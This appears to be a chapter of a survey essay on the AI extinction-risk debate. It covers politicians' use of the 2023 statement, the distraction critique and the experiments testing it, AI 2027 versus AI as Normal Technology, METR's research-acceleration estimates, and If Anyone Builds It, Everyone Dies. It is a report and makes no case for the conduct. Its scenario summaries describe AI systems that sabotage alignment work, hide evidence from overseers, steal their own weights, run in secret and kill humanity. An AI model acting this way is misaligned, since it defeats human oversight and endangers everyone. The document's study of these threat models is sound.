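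The statement gave politicians a sentence they could read aloud. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted all of it to the European Parliament on 13 September. She then called for the quick adoption of the EU's AI Act and for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. In the same speech, von der Leyen (2023) offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. She was using the warning to support the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed well before the statement was written.

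Sunak (2023) quoted the whole sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October. He counted losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act when many of the largest AI developers were themselves warning of the danger. He then announced a government AI Safety Institute and proposed the expert panel whose work became the *International AI Safety Report*.

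That is unusually direct evidence of influence, since Sunak gave the developers' warnings as a reason for acting. The signatures of the company heads, which the vague wording had helped to attract, were apparently useful to him. However, a politician's stated reason may not be his real one, and Sunak had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. The speech is better evidence that the statement helped him explain his policy than that it led him to adopt it.

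At the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park the following week, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration does not use the word "extinction", but it warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also names bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content, and calls all of these issues "critically important".

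### What the critics said

In 2015, Andrew Ng called talk of killer robots a distraction from job losses. After the pause letter, researchers who studied AI's present harms made distraction one of their main objections. Some of them had written a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", which was the letter's first reference for the "profound risks" of AI. They did not think the paper supported the letter.

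In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed this on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the well-being of future generations because there could be so many of them. In their view, fears about imaginary "digital minds" took attention from harms such as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

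The claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was overstated. Its signatories asked about propaganda and job losses, and wanted companies to be liable for harm. But they said nothing about the workers who label data and filter disturbing outputs, or the artists whose work companies used without permission.

The simplest version of the criticism is about public attention. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well", so that misinformation and threats to privacy look trivial beside the end of humanity. This is a psychological claim that an experiment can test. Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, made the point more personally, telling Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". A piece published by the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar complaint on behalf of people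 and the environment.

A different claim concerns what governments regulate and what funders pay for. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, and that this competition helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The editors added that an arms race in military AI was already under way and could cause a different kind of doomsday.

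The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the claim about regulation more bluntly that August, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that company laboratories publish "pseudoscientific research reports" that direct regulators toward imaginary dangers. The real dangers they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They described the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer as toothless. They also objected that too much AI research came from companies or industry-funded academic groups, and wanted policymakers to rely on independent research, including social science.

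Part of Hanna and Bender's case depended on the claim that language models could not reason, and they compared the models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". That claim no longer fits models that can prove new theorems, and without it, it is much harder to call the danger a fantasy. But someone the police wrongly arrested because of faulty software has the same complaint, however capable other AI systems are.

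Gebru and colleagues also warned that if people talk about AI as a mind with its own intentions, they may blame the machine for harm and forget the company that built it, which the company might prefer. This concern applies whether or not the machine is intelligent, because a company can be responsible for an autonomous system it chose to release.

The critics also cared about who gets heard. The *Nature* editorial complained that a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominated the conversation. It quoted Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, who said that the industry's letters drew boundaries around who counted as an expert. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, artists, gig workers and people traumatised by filtering AI outputs. They also didn't want academics to decide for everyone, because they thought many academics depended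 on Silicon Valley's money. The meeting in Downing Street is an example of the access they objected to, though prime ministers also meet the heads of large companies that haven't issued warnings about extinction.

Bender has kept up the criticism. She and Hanna published a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. In May 2026 she told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). By then she was combining the distraction criticism with the marketing criticism. Either could be true without the other. For example, a sincere warning from someone with nothing to sell could still distract people.

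### Price's low bar

One reply is that people can care about both kinds of harm, as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said when he released the extinction statement. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, added that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. These replies are fair, but they don't settle how a government should divide its staff between the two kinds of harm.

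In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues against the *Nature* editorial that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* to fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

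An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so Price wanted a much stricter standard. His rough guide was commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even at those odds, a danger to all eight billion people alive means 800 expected deaths. At odds of 1 in 100, it means 80 million.

So people who want us to take the danger seriously need only show that it isn't negligible, while anyone who dismisses it has to be almost certain that it is. Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain, and he called their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

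Price considered two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. He replied that safety decisions often have to rely on rough expert judgement, as they did with *Challenger*. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a large enough disaster justifies attention however improbable it is, anyone can demand our time by inventing one. Price granted that this was a reasonable worry but said it didn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts gave were far from tiny.

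Price's argument is a good reply to the editorial's headline, which told people to stop talking about the subject, but it is less useful as a guide to spending. A large expected loss justifies spending money only if the money is likely to reduce the loss, which Ng had doubted in 2015. A critic who thinks extinction deserves some attention can also accept Price's principle and still believe that extinction gets too much. Price recommended that researchers work on near and distant risks together, but didn't say how much attention each should get.

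### Does the criticism hold together?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction criticism as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

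They agreed that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also agreed that executives had a lot of influence, but executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have had plenty while playing risks down. They found little evidence that companies consistently steered debate towards the future. For instance, when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive publicly called its outputs "unacceptable".

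Their main example on legislation was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which covers loss of control. Politicians do now legislate for such risks, though the new law doesn't show that they neglect deepfakes as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the criticism was "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three letters. Readers may want to take this affiliation into account, but the argument is clear enough for them to check each step.

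Those who reply to this charge are most convincing when they point out that critics often saw two things grow together after ChatGPT and assumed that one had caused the other. They are less convincing when they argue that attention to present harms has stayed steady or grown, because critics can reply that it would have grown more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some distraction was possible. For example, someone worried about biased software might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

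The 2023 speeches don't fully support either side. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement while pressing Parliament to adopt a law that covers many present harms, the opposite of what *Nature*'s editors feared. Sunak quoted it in a speech in which he promised "not to rush to regulate", which is closer to their prediction. But he gave his general belief in innovation as the reason, and he wanted the new institute to examine bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks.

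### Testing distraction with headlines

The claim about public attention was the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it on 10,800 different people in three online experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

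One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The last column gives P values, adjusted for testing many hypotheses,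 which indicate how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
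| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is small, but participants read only five headlines. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if fear of extinction displaced other worries. In the first experiment, the increase in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm was significant. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

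The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The result just missed significance after the adjustment. It deserves attention because this measure is the closest to the critics' claim that bias and misinformation look trivial next to the end of humanity.

The third experiment, which had more participants, did not repeat the result. Its estimate was slightly positive, and the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is unlikely in that sample. But everyone in the third experiment was American, while half the participants in the second were British. Participants in the third also rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, which may have changed how they used the scale. The fall was probably a fluke, but an effect among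 British readers can't be ruled out.

The ratings are also a limited measure of distraction. Participants could rate every danger as serious, because a high score for one didn't limit the score they could give another. They gave existential and immediate risks about the same rating for impact, which suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't distinguish human extinction from a biased hiring program very well. And the experiments measured opinions after one short exposure, so they couldn't detect the effect of seeing such headlines every week for a year.

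Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the simple claim that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about present harms. They can't settle the claims about regulation, funding and who gets heard, because those depend on the choices of a few editors, officials and grant-makers. An official might remain just as worried about biased software after reading the extinction statement and still assign her only two technical experts to loss of control. To find out whether that happened, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and witness lists, and estimate what the same institutions would have done without the letters. In Britain, they would need to know how the government would otherwise have used the £100 million it spent on its taskforce, and whether any of it would have gone to the people Gebru and colleagues had in mind.

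## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology (2025)

The open letters said very little about how or when people would lose control of AI. In April 2025, two long texts addressed both questions and came to opposite conclusions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story in which people lose control by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people could stay in control of it without any technical breakthrough.

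### The story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had worked on OpenAI's governance team. He left the company in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Another former OpenAI employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had already published a forecast called *Situational Awareness*, which researchers later tested on AI experts. Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed *Human Compatible*. Alexander rewrote the others' material to make it engaging, and describes himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as a part-time volunteer.

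The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its best models to speed up its own AI research.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps researchers write code | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person | 4 times |
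| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any person | 50 times |

In AI 2027, the problem begins with training. OpenBrain mostly rewards its models for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but where nobody can check the answer, a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. Agent-4 ends up caring about success and about advancing AI research, and treats the company's written rules as a nuisance. It secretly plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own aims.

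Then OpenBrain's researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, and the copies get better at some alignment work, which suggests that Agent-4 had been sabotaging that work. Probes for signs of deception inside the network also raise alarms, although they have raised false ones before. Somebody leaks the findings to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop, while a Chinese company is only two months behind, using a copy of Agent-2 that Chinese spies stole.

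In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 then gains power mainly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and keeps alarming evidence from the committee. December 2027 is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, though hardly anyone notices. In 2030 a later system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, which branches from the same decision, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

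The scenario in AI 2027 resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that the researchers get a warning. It is also a reply to LeCun, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous machine without safeguards. OpenBrain has safeguards that partly work, but six members of the committee fear a rival more than the danger suggested by the inconclusive evidence in a memo.

### The forecasts underneath

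The speeds in the table refer only to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of training. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better methods and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the story. If *m* is the multiplier for algorithmic progress, then:

overall speed = ½*m* + ½

In AI 2027, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast by June 2027, and overall progress is about five times as fast. The scenario also allows for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its research only goes four times as fast because coding is just one part of it.

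The date for the superhuman coder relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the longest tasks that models can handle. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months from 2024. If it kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 54-fold between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and March 2027. But the scenario requires models that can reliably complete tasks that take people years by then. A 54-fold increase would reach two working years only if models could already handle tasks of about nine working days in April 2025, which they couldn't.

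The forecast therefore depends heavily on the doublings continuing to get faster. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 months, so the task length becomes infinite by a fixed date, however weak the models were at the start. It is hard to tell this curve from steady doubling with only a year or so of data, yet the two give very different dates.

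AI 2027 estimates how long each step from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take human researchers alone, then adjusts for the expected help from AI. It puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027, but says the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

The title is also easy to misread. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen all thought it would probably arrive later. When the scenario came out, the median forecast was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. The authors added a note explaining this to the top of the scenario seven months after publication.

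### What a date adds and hides

Bostrom and Russell explained why people might lose control of a machine without specifying who would be involved. A dated scenario like "AI 2027" has to specify this, which exposes assumptions that a general argument can leave out. In the scenario, for instance, Agent-3 stops reasoning in written English and uses streams of numbers that people can't read. "AI 2027" says that if advanced models kept reasoning in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and its story would be more optimistic. Researchers can therefore watch for whether models stop reasoning in English.

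Dates also let readers check a forecaster's record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the 2021 scenario's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded. The later parts of *AI 2027*, in which officials, voters and generals react to AI, depend heavily on predictions about society.

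Readers caught up in a story are unlikely to work out how improbable it is that everything in it will come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11 per cent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but said it is worth working through a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely.

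The total risk of losing control could be higher than 11 per cent, because it depends on all the stories that end badly, and we can't tell from one story how many others there are. For example, a company could feel rushed without China stealing anything, and people could lose control in ways nobody has written down.

### Why change might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is when people and firms start using those products, and diffusion is the wider spread of their use through society. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only invention.

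"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity. Factory owners who installed them gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use made up no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours.

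"AI as Normal Technology" predicts even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's software for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that the doctor had spotted the problem first. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be cautious about the next product.

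"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an AI system has to prove itself on less important work before a company trusts it with anything important. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. The paper also lists ways to control a system without approving its every action, including audits, automatic shut-offs and giving it access only to what it needs.

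This works well against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that understands them and behaves until it is powerful, which was Bostrom's point. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can look inside a system and use other AI to help detect lies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does both and finds evidence of deception. The two texts therefore disagree partly about whether an organisation under pressure would act on worrying but unclear evidence. The essay's examples of self-driving cars and aviation, where careless companies eventually lost out, give some reason for optimism, but those companies' failures were visible and regulators could punish them.

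The argument from diffusion also has a gap. Hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI, but the company that builds a model can use it for research as soon as training ends, and that is where OpenBrain loses control in AI 2027. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a self-improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory, which better technical design can't remove. That is convincing for medicine, where trials on patients take years, but less so for AI research, since many of the experiments run on the company's own computers.

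*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is the same sort of thing as earlier technologies.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. They also reject numerical estimates of the danger from AI, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Price had already answered this objection by arguing that rough expert judgement is often the best available.

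"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and recover from them. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, or require closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The paper criticises nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. It argues that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already too widespread for this to work. It also argues that if everyone depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, and that a society that had relied on restrictions would have little else to protect it once they failed.

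Some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, make sense on either view of AI. But the essay acknowledges that others would help on one view and do harm on the other. Making powerful models widely available would help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody could control. Resilience is poorly suited to the disaster in *AI 2027*, which leaves people unable to recover.

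The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with the essay that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought AI's dangers were unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that their arguments about jobs and safety are separate. They accept that an attacker can do damage with AI long before ordinary organisations have learned to use it. The same is presumably true of an AI acting on its own, so slow adoption would offer little protection against one.

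### Readers and revisions

Both texts had many more readers than their authors expected. Bengio recommended the scenario, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, "has reportedly read it", according to the newsletter post *On different worldviews*. If he has, the scenario reached the White House, but that doesn't show whether it changed a decision there. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) linked the attention Kokotajlo received to the boldness of the claims.

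Narayanan and Kapoor called their essay the most influential thing either of them had done. People in charge of AI strategy at various companies told them it matched what they already thought but had begun to doubt because of the hype. The legal review site Jotwell praised the title as a catchphrase for sceptical lawyers and policy experts. Interest rose again in August 2025, after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this strange, since their argument was about slow adoption and didn't require models to stop improving. Some of those readers' interest in the essay apparently depended on how good the latest model was.

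The AI 2027 team made several corrections. In July 2025 it updated its model, which made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. By November, the median forecasts for AGI had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. In December the team replaced a graph of AI's expected progress because it had drawn the original curve incorrectly. The story kept its original dates, so a reader in 2026 would have found a vivid account of 2027 alongside notes in which the team said it now expected the main events to happen later.

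The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of *Common Ground*, which lists eleven points on which members of both camps agree. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it reaches what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. If strong AGI arrived within ten years, they think the result would not be normal at all. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that no current AI should control critical systems, and that a company secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly would be dangerous.

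The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience in the real world, and expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides' agreement on audits and whistleblower protection is more useful to a government than either text alone, because the government can support these measures without first deciding who is right about 2027.

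### Both accounts in December 2026

The best test of the story so far comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed.

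If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the formula in AI 2027, algorithmic progress would then be about 2.4 times as fast. In the scenario, Agent-1 eventually doubles the speed of algorithmic progress and Agent-2 triples it in January 2027. By this rough comparison, Anthropic in late 2026 looks close to the scenario's original schedule, a year after the authors moved their forecasts later.

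The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The same formula would put algorithmic progress at about 1.2 to 4 times normal. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI tends to do best.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. An analysis of Anthropic's code output by Kwa, who works at METR, helps explain how this can happen. If the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck and takes half of her time, even instant coding can at most double what she produces, and she may spend the extra effort testing ideas that fail. AI's share of a company's code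 is therefore a poor measure of how fast its research is going.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, and nothing at Anthropic or DeepMind contradicts that. But they also thought the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, and METR's findings make that view harder to defend. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

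*AI as Normal Technology* has matched the economy well so far. In May 2026 American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation, whereas *AI 2027* predicted turmoil for junior programmers by the end of 2026. Spending on AI has grown much faster than the economy has changed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Firms can start paying for AI long before they reorganise their work around it, just as factory owners bought electric motors long before they reorganised their factories to suit them.

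In November 2025, both camps thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's recent proofs already contradict this, at least in mathematics, and the shared prediction has held up worse than most of the ones they disputed. The break-ins of July 2026 gave each camp some support, because AI systems acted without permission but people noticed and stopped them.

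The fact that the economy still looks ordinary can't settle the dispute yet, because *AI 2027* has AI transforming the economy only in 2028, after people have lost control. Narayanan and Kapoor also said 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". A company could automate nearly all of its research during 2027 while life outside looked much the same. Outsiders would then depend on reports such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

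## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025)

*AI 2027* includes one ending in which people slow AI development and keep control. Five months later, in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that slowing down would not be enough. They think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that governments should ban attempts to build one anywhere in the world.

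### From forum posts to a best-seller

Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for Asterisk, that he wanted to build a superintelligence at the time. He soon decided that one would be dangerous and explained why in very long posts on the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly between 2005 and 2008. Soares joined in 2014 and is now MIRI's president.

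Yudkowsky also wrote a Harry Potter novel that hundreds of thousands of people read online. In his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It*, Scott Alexander says that MIT students working on AI safety tell him in public that an adviser got them interested, but admit in private that it was the fan fiction. This is only an anecdote, but it describes slow influence through a few committed readers, which experiments can hardly detect. According to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Yudkowsky also helped some of the leading AI companies get started, so his writing, like Bostrom's, may have sped up the work he feared.

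Yudkowsky reached a much larger audience in March 2023 with an essay in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought that month's pause letter asked for too little, so he had not signed it. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, limit how much computing power anyone could use for training, and track the sale of chips. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. A reporter raised the essay at the White House, and critics have quoted the line about airstrikes ever since.

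The book was aimed at the general public. When Alexander was giving out AI safety grants, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected groups lacked, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Most people in the field thought cautious language would keep academics, companies and officials listening, but MIRI thought the public was tired of it and might respond to a blunt case.

The book entered the *New York Times* lists at number seven for print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcovers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected endorsements in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book. As with Russell's book, people could recommend it without accepting its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI would lead to extinction but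 thought its proposals deserved serious consideration.

Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* called the book a must-read that September, and a month later Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The book may have helped persuade him, or he may have welcomed it because he already agreed.

### The argument

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's argument step by step. The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers choose the training method, but they can't read the billions of weights it produces. AI is therefore "grown, not crafted", and its makers understand it about as well as parents understand their baby's DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that current AI could kill everyone, and they don't predict when a superintelligence will arrive.

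Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that training gives AI goals. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wants to win, and they use "want" to mean only this kind of behavior. Systems that pursue goals succeed more often, so a process that rewards success will tend to produce them.

Training doesn't settle which goals an AI has. Evolution favoured people who had children, but people ended up loving ice cream and using contraception. Alexander retells the book's story of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat with it all day. If its goal is slightly different, it prefers artificial chat partners and doesn't need people. With another small change, it prefers strings of nonsense that set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation. While Mink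 was weak, each version would have told its makers that it enjoyed talking to people.

A machine with such goals would take the resources people live on, because more resources help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence). This might kill everyone as a side effect, for example if waste heat from its factories boiled the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting such a machine to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

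Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable, whose company runs it on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable plants its plans in the weaker version that the company sells, and copies of that version steal Sable's weights and run it in secret. Sable then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives people cancer a month later. People give Sable enormous computing power to find cures, and they die once it can run the factories and power stations without them. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story only as an example, because they think people can't predict how an AI would kill them.

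The book also argues that engineers will have only one chance to make superhuman AI safe, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. It compares the task to building a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch; building a nuclear reactor, which can run out of control faster than people can react; and securing computers against opponents who are looking for mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty. Collier reports that it would require international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024, while companies train their largest models on tens of thousands. The treaty would also ban research into training AI more efficiently. Members would bomb a rogue state's data centres when necessary, even if that state threatened nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades, and suggest using the time to make people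 more intelligent so that they can solve the problem.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, separates three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for at length from two that they mostly assume. Collier adds another premise, that takeoff will be fast.

| Premise | Support in the book |
|---|---|
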